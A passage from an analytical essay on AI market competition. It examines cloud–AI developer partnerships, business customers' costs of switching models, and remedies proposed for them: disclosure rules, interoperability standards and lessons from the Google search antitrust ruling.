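The Remote Labor Index, one measure of model progress, tracks how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

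Two of the three scenarios assumed a plateau, so Kshirsagar and Chen's framework now points to the remaining one, which they dismissed. In that scenario, the number of leading developers stays small because few companies can afford to train the best models, which is close to Korinek and Vipra's view. Slow depreciation could still help a cloud company raise money for training, but Kshirsagar and Chen accept that lock-in matters less because customers choose based on quality.

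They also assume that customers would stay because leaving would mean using a worse model. That follows only if the same developer stays ahead. Wang and colleagues found that 78% of the companies they surveyed used OpenAI in production and 44% used Anthropic, but Anthropic's reach had grown by 25% since May 2025, the largest increase of any leading developer. They attribute this growth to Anthropic's newest models, which three-quarters of its customers were using. In Anthropic's table of Remote Labor Index scores, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores about 21%, roughly half of Fable's score. Customers have a strong reason to switch when a gap that large opens.

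Wang and colleagues call the result "an emerging oligopoly". They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, so they have an interest in the idea that leading developers will stay ahead. Even so, their data show a few developers supplying most large companies but competing hard for each company's spending, a market that none of the three scenarios covers.

### The partnerships loosened

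Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement twice after Kshirsagar and Chen finished their draft. Microsoft announced the first set of terms on 28 October 2025, about two weeks after the date on the draft (Microsoft, 2025), and the second on 27 April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Several of the October terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future form of AI whose arrival an expert panel would have to verify.

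| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where developers can get OpenAI's models | Azure only until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Any cloud, though new products normally reach Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products run to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | To 2030, with a cap on the total |

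The October agreement also ended Microsoft's right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. In return, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

Amazon then became an important partner of OpenAI too. In February 2026 it agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $35 billion of that subject to conditions (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's computing. Its models became generally available through Bedrock that June at the same prices OpenAI charged directly, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *OpenAI models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock are now generally available* (2026).

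Anthropic spread its business even more widely. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in it and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing, according to THE Journal's *AI Giants Form Partnership with Multibillion-Dollar Investments and Massive Azure Compute Deal* (2025). The deal put Claude on the three largest clouds. In April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Google, which already owned about 14% of Anthropic, committed up to $40 billion that month, Fortune (2026) reports. Amazon remained Anthropic's main cloud supplier.

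These deals make it less likely that a cloud provider will gain cloud customers by selling computing cheaply to an AI developer. If Microsoft sells computing to OpenAI at a loss, some of the businesses that OpenAI wins as a result will now run its models on Amazon's cloud instead of Azure. Microsoft would still gain from its stake in OpenAI and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

The deals also create a different risk to competition, because an investor in two rival developers gains less when one takes customers from the other. Microsoft and Amazon have each committed money to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google has a large stake in a developer that competes with its own Gemini models. Kshirsagar's description of separate camps is therefore out of date, but his view that the gains would go largely to infrastructure owners has held up better.

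The new arrangements make it easier for customers to change models but also give them more reason to stay with their cloud company. OpenAI (2026) promoted the availability of its models on Amazon's cloud by promising that customers could keep their existing security and compliance arrangements. Kshirsagar and Chen had counted such arrangements among the costs of switching. But spending on OpenAI's models through Bedrock also counts towards the minimum a customer has committed to spend with Amazon.

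Some exclusivity has also returned. Amazon is the only outside cloud company that can distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. The two companies are also developing a system in which agents remember earlier work and operate across a customer's software. A business could copy its instructions to another model fairly easily, but moving agents that depend on stored memory and many connections to its software would take more work.

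### What business customers have done

Asoni and colleagues surveyed organisations in May 2025. They recruited through the mailing list of a Harvard institute that studies digital business, and only 323 people, 0.5% of those contacted, gave usable answers. Of the 281 who answered about models, 80% said their organisation used more than one and 38% said it used at least four. Of the 171 who answered about cloud computing, 47% reported more than one supplier.

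The response rate was low and people keen on AI were probably more likely to reply, so it is unsafe to apply these percentages to businesses in general. The most common uses were summarising information and help with writing. Employees can switch between ChatGPT and Claude for these tasks without any engineering, so the survey provides little evidence about the deep integrations that concern Kshirsagar and Chen.

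Wang and colleagues' survey, published in January 2026, is more relevant to whether business customers can switch because it covers 100 senior executives at large companies that were actively using AI. Of these companies, 81% were using or testing models from three or more developers. Less than a year earlier, the share was 68%. The firm that ran the survey did not choose respondents at random, and Wang and colleagues warn that companies with advanced AI programmes may be over-represented.

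A company that uses several models may still find each one hard to replace. An insurer, for example, might depend on an OpenAI model to sort claims and on Claude to write software. Wang and colleagues found signs of this difficulty: companies kept using older OpenAI models because they worked well enough, and switching costs were rising. But large companies had also moved away from retraining models on their own data and towards using written instructions and sending different tasks to different models, which should make replacing a model easier.

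There is some direct evidence of switching. Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI, reports that 55% of chief information officers had changed language models at least once, mainly to save money. A change could affect a single chatbot or a core system, and Dataiku benefits when companies expect to switch. Even so, the figure suggests that a company's first choice is not usually permanent.

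Coding tools may be harder to replace. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) judges that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is so embedded in companies' software testing and compliance work that a change of model would not displace it. But an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thought Anthropic still had to create switching costs by becoming part of how its customers operate.

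Some American companies have gone outside the coalitions. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, capable and easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They cited Airbnb and DoorDash, among others. The FTC staff had earlier described DoorDash using Bedrock to run its voice assistant, so a company that deals with a coalition can still try an outsider's models. The chairs wanted to limit the use of Chinese models on security grounds, and they warned that companies would need years to remove them. If they are right, newcomers can win customers from the coalitions, but those customers may then have trouble switching again.

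## The remedies he proposes

In their draft, Kshirsagar and Chen propose two remedies, both mild by antitrust standards. Companies that build AI infrastructure with government support would have to disclose more about its costs, and competition authorities would promote standards that make it easier to switch suppliers. They do not propose breaking up cloud companies or banning their partnerships with AI developers. They also do not ask for new accounting rules, although they hope disclosure will push companies towards more realistic depreciation.

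They say that regulators could adopt both remedies "without requiring new legislation", but they name no statute that would give a regulator the power.

### Disclosure

The disclosure duty in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* would cover any AI infrastructure project that receives public funding, a tax incentive, access to the power grid or regulatory approval. Few large data centres could avoid it, since almost all need a grid connection and permits. The company would have to report:

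- how long it expects its computing hardware to be worth running, and how its capital needs would change under other assumptions;
- what it expects to spend on replacing that hardware;
- how much AI revenue it needs to cover its costs;
- the terms of its partnerships, including what partners pay for computing, how it allocates scarce capacity, and any exclusivity;
- investments and loans from its equipment suppliers;
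- how hard its customers would find it to leave, including the length of their contracts and the penalties for ending them early.

The first three items concern the first step in Kshirsagar and Chen's argument, that slow depreciation helps a cloud company raise money cheaply. The partnership terms concern the next step, that the company passes this benefit to an AI developer as cheap computing. Investors and regulators could respond to what they learned from the disclosures, but disclosure itself would not stop either practice.

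Securities filings already contain much of the accounting information, including depreciation periods and yearly spending on equipment. They mainly lack a separate figure for AI chips, since the published depreciation periods cover servers and network equipment in general. Investors can already see so much that adding this figure would probably change few minds.

Disclosing partnership terms would add much more information. Microsoft's accounts show how much revenue it receives from OpenAI, but not whether OpenAI pays less than another customer of its size would. FTC staff could not make that comparison even with internal documents. The claim about cheap computing is the least documented step in Kshirsagar and Chen's argument, and disclosure could show whether it is right.

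A developer that sells shares to the public must disclose more about itself. Anthropic filed a prospectus (Form S-1) with US regulators in 2026. US rules require an S-1 to describe the main risks to the business and its dealings with major shareholders. The company must also attach its most important contracts, though it can black out confidential terms that are not material to investors. A prospectus can therefore show how far a developer depends on one cloud company. But its purpose is to inform investors, and the developer need not compare its computing prices with those its rivals pay.

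Whether the disclosure duty needs a new law depends on the kind of government support. An agency that awards grants at its discretion can often attach reporting conditions. A state utility commission has good reason to ask how long a data centre will need power, because other customers may have to pay for new power lines if the centre closes early. The commission would find it harder to justify questions about OpenAI's contracts with insurers. Legislatures usually set the conditions for tax breaks, so adding a disclosure condition would often require a new law.

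The trigger also fits the problem imperfectly, because the company that applies for a grid connection may be a landlord that owns the building but none of the chips. The FTC has a more direct route. It can order companies to report on their business without accusing them of anything, as it did for its partnership study. It could ask every large cloud company for its partnership terms, whether or not a project had government support.

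The FTC could also keep the answers confidential. Kshirsagar and Chen want investors to use the information, which implies publishing it. But if Microsoft, Amazon and Google could read one another's prices and capacity terms, they might find it easier to avoid competing on them. Kshirsagar and Chen do not discuss this risk in the draft.

### Interoperability

Kshirsagar and Chen want standards in three areas. A common model interface, covering testing, monitoring and retraining as well as ordinary requests, would let a business change models without rewriting its software. Data export rules would let the business take its records and training examples with it in a standard format. Common approaches to cloud security and compliance would save it from repeating the whole approval process with a new supplier.

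These standards address the fourth step in the argument, where businesses build so much around a model that they cannot easily leave. If leaving stays easy, customers can enjoy low introductory prices and then move when prices rise. This is the stronger of the two proposals because it would help customers however long chips actually last, even if Kshirsagar and Chen are wrong about the accounting.

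The draft asks competition authorities to "promote" standards, which they could do now by publishing guidance or bringing companies together. Government departments could also favour suppliers that follow the standards. But US antitrust agencies can generally control a company's interfaces only through a settlement or after proving a violation, so a general requirement that AI suppliers adopt the standards would almost certainly need an act of Congress. Kshirsagar and Chen's claim about legislation therefore holds for voluntary standards, but they also say that the major suppliers resist portability, which suggests that voluntary standards would not be enough.

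Model interfaces need the least intervention. Kshirsagar and Chen call OpenAI's request format "a de facto standard" and suggest that authorities might formalise and extend it. They also mention tools such as LangChain, which sit between a company's software and its models so that the company can swap one model for another.

The Model Context Protocol similarly standardizes connections between models and other software. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. An insurer that builds one connector to its claims database can use it with models from several developers. No regulator required either standard, and developers trying to win customers from OpenAI had their own reasons to accept its format.

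Neither standard removes the need to test and approve a new model or to move an agent's stored memory. Data export and security approvals are better targets for regulators, because a supplier with many customers gains little by making it easier for them to leave.

The European Union has already acted on data export. Kshirsagar and Chen wrote in October 2025 that there had been no regulatory intervention on interoperability, but the EU's Data Act had begun to apply a month earlier. It lets cloud customers leave with no more than two months' notice and normally gives the provider 30 days to complete the move. Providers must let customers take their data with them and, from 12 January 2027, may no longer charge for the switch, including for transferring the data out.

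The Data Act leaves some barriers to switching in place. Its definition of switching charges excludes penalties for ending a contract early, which Kshirsagar and Chen list among the main obstacles to leaving. It also can't spare a business the work of retraining staff or rewriting instructions that suit one model. But it will provide useful evidence about whether transfer fees and slow exits are what hold customers back. If they are, European businesses should start to switch cloud providers more often in 2027.

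### Whether standards would come too early

Kshirsagar and Chen expect companies to object that standards are premature in such a fast-changing market and would weaken the incentive to innovate. They reply that telephone networks, payment systems and email all developed with common interfaces. A standard can set how products connect while leaving companies free to compete on how the products work. They also argue that by the time the market settles or harm is proven, customers will be locked in.

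This is a good answer for data export, because a regulator can require suppliers to hand over a customer's records without predicting how AI will develop.

It is less convincing for model interfaces. A standard written in 2025 around single requests and answers could have missed the memory and software connections that now make agents hard to move. Revising an official standard can take years, and suppliers might have to support an outdated design in the meantime. Regulators could avoid much of this problem by starting with data export and leaving the details of interfaces to the industry.

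### What the Google search ruling decided

Kshirsagar and Chen's main evidence for acting early is the US government's case against Google over internet search. In his October 2025 post, Kshirsagar writes that the remedy "focused on reducing switching costs" and that the same principle applies to AI. That does not accurately describe the court's order. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Amit Mehta (2025) rejected or narrowed most of the government's requests.

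| The government's request | Mehta's decision |
|---|---|
| End exclusive distribution deals | Granted, for the Gemini app as well as search |
| Ban payments for default placement | Refused, but he may reconsider |
| Make Google sell its Chrome browser | Refused |
| Show users a choice of search engines | Refused |
| Share data from Google's index of the web regularly | Granted once per competitor, with less data |
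| Share data on users' searches | Granted in part, excluding data for training AI models |
| Make Google report its investments | Refused |

Google paid its distributors more than $26 billion in 2021. Mehta thought a ban on payments could badly hurt phone makers and browser developers, and that many would keep Google as the default anyway, so Google would save the money it used to pay them. Google can still buy default placement, as long as the deal is not exclusive and does not tie the payment to keeping the default for more than a year. These limits give Apple and Samsung more freedom to work with rivals, but they do not make switching easier for users.

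The data-sharing order was meant to help rivals that had too few searches to learn from, partly because Google's contracts had directed about half of all US searches to Google. That problem is closer to the data barrier that worries Korinek and Vipra than to a customer's difficulty in changing supplier.

The ruling does support Kshirsagar's point about timing. Mehta found that search had been "frozen" for more than ten years, and that ending the exclusive terms would not by itself restore competition. Google had used those years to build a better product and collect much more data, so distributors would probably still choose it.

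But Mehta could act only because he had already found that Google broke the law. He rejected the investment-reporting requirement because it had nothing to do with Google's illegal conduct. US courts have not found that the AI partnerships broke the law, so the ruling gives regulators no authority to impose Kshirsagar's remedies before there is a violation.

Mehta and Kshirsagar also disagree about the AI boom. Mehta called generative AI "highly competitive", with many new entrants and plenty of capital. He was more willing to let the payments continue because investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into companies that might challenge Google. Kshirsagar and Chen doubt that this spending can last. If it stops, Google may lose the rivals that Mehta was counting on.

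Critics of the data-sharing order think its details will make it ineffective. *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*, a Knight-Georgetown Institute commentary in Tech Policy Press, notes that competitors will receive a single snapshot of the web index, without Google's signals of which pages are popular or reliable. They would learn that a page exists, but not whether it is worth revisiting. By the commentary's figures, Google collects as much data on users' searches in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing does in 17 years, so an occasional copy would soon be out of date.

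The economist Sumit Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work Even if Company Stays on Top*, is more hopeful about data sharing if the data is fresh and the price is fair. A Google competitor helped fund the research behind his article. He expects little from the limits on default contracts, and notes that Apple agreed to build Gemini into Siri soon after the final judgment in December 2025. The same details would matter for Kshirsagar's data export standards, because a business that receives its records late, or without the labels that make them usable, is not much freer to leave.

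Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to reverse the decision allowing payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google asked the court to throw out the monopoly finding, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October. The Justice Department and Google jointly requested a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing in the trial court over how to carry out the existing order. The government sued in 2020, and the remedy could still be strengthened or thrown out.

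### Stronger measures

Sitaraman and Narechania's proposals would interfere with the partnerships more directly. A duty to offer access on equal terms would require Microsoft to charge OpenAI and its rivals the same price for comparable computing. This would end any special discount, and no one would have to settle how long chips last. Deciding what is comparable would be difficult, however, because OpenAI buys far more computing than a start-up and large customers normally pay less.

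Separate ownership would go further, because a cloud company with no stake in a developer would have less reason to favour it. But AI developers rely on cloud companies for tens of billions of dollars of investment as well as for computing. If developers could not replace that money, fewer companies might be able to train leading models.

US courts seem unlikely to order separation on their own. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to make Google sell parts of its advertising technology business, although she had found that it held an illegal monopoly. Mehta had required strong evidence that illegal conduct caused Google's dominance before he would consider a break-up. A general rule separating cloud companies from AI developers would therefore probably need legislation, although the agencies could challenge particular investments under existing merger law. Vaheesan (2026), in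 *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, criticises both judges' decisions as too weak for the offences. He works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

Sitaraman also wants the government to supply some computing itself. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which he directs, argued for this in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). In a passage quoted in the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood's notes, the paper defines public AI as a combination of publicly owned cloud infrastructure, data and models with regulation like that of public utilities. A public cloud could rent chips to newcomers without favouring a partner. But it would do little for a business already tied to a private supplier, and it would need an enormous budget to affect commercial prices.

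Kshirsagar uses the term "public AI" differently in *The Promise of "Public AI"*, his summary of a 2025 conference report that he wrote with his colleague Sophie Luskin. There it means systems designed from the start to be accountable to the public. The summary is about how state governments should adopt AI rather than competition between suppliers.

His more relevant proposal came in May 2025, when he and eleven other Princeton researchers advised the US government on its AI research strategy. In Princeton CITP's *Comments of Researchers at Princeton University on the 2025 National AI R&D* (2025), they described open models as a possible "antidote" to the concentration of power in a few technology companies. They asked for sustained federal investment in computing so that universities could study and develop these models.

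Open models could help business customers too. A company with its own copy of a model can move it to another cloud provider and keep using it for as long as it likes. The developer of a closed model can withdraw the version a company has tested. The Princeton researchers complained that this had happened to academics. Kshirsagar and Chen's draft cites open-weight models as evidence that models are becoming interchangeable, but its remedies do not include support for them.
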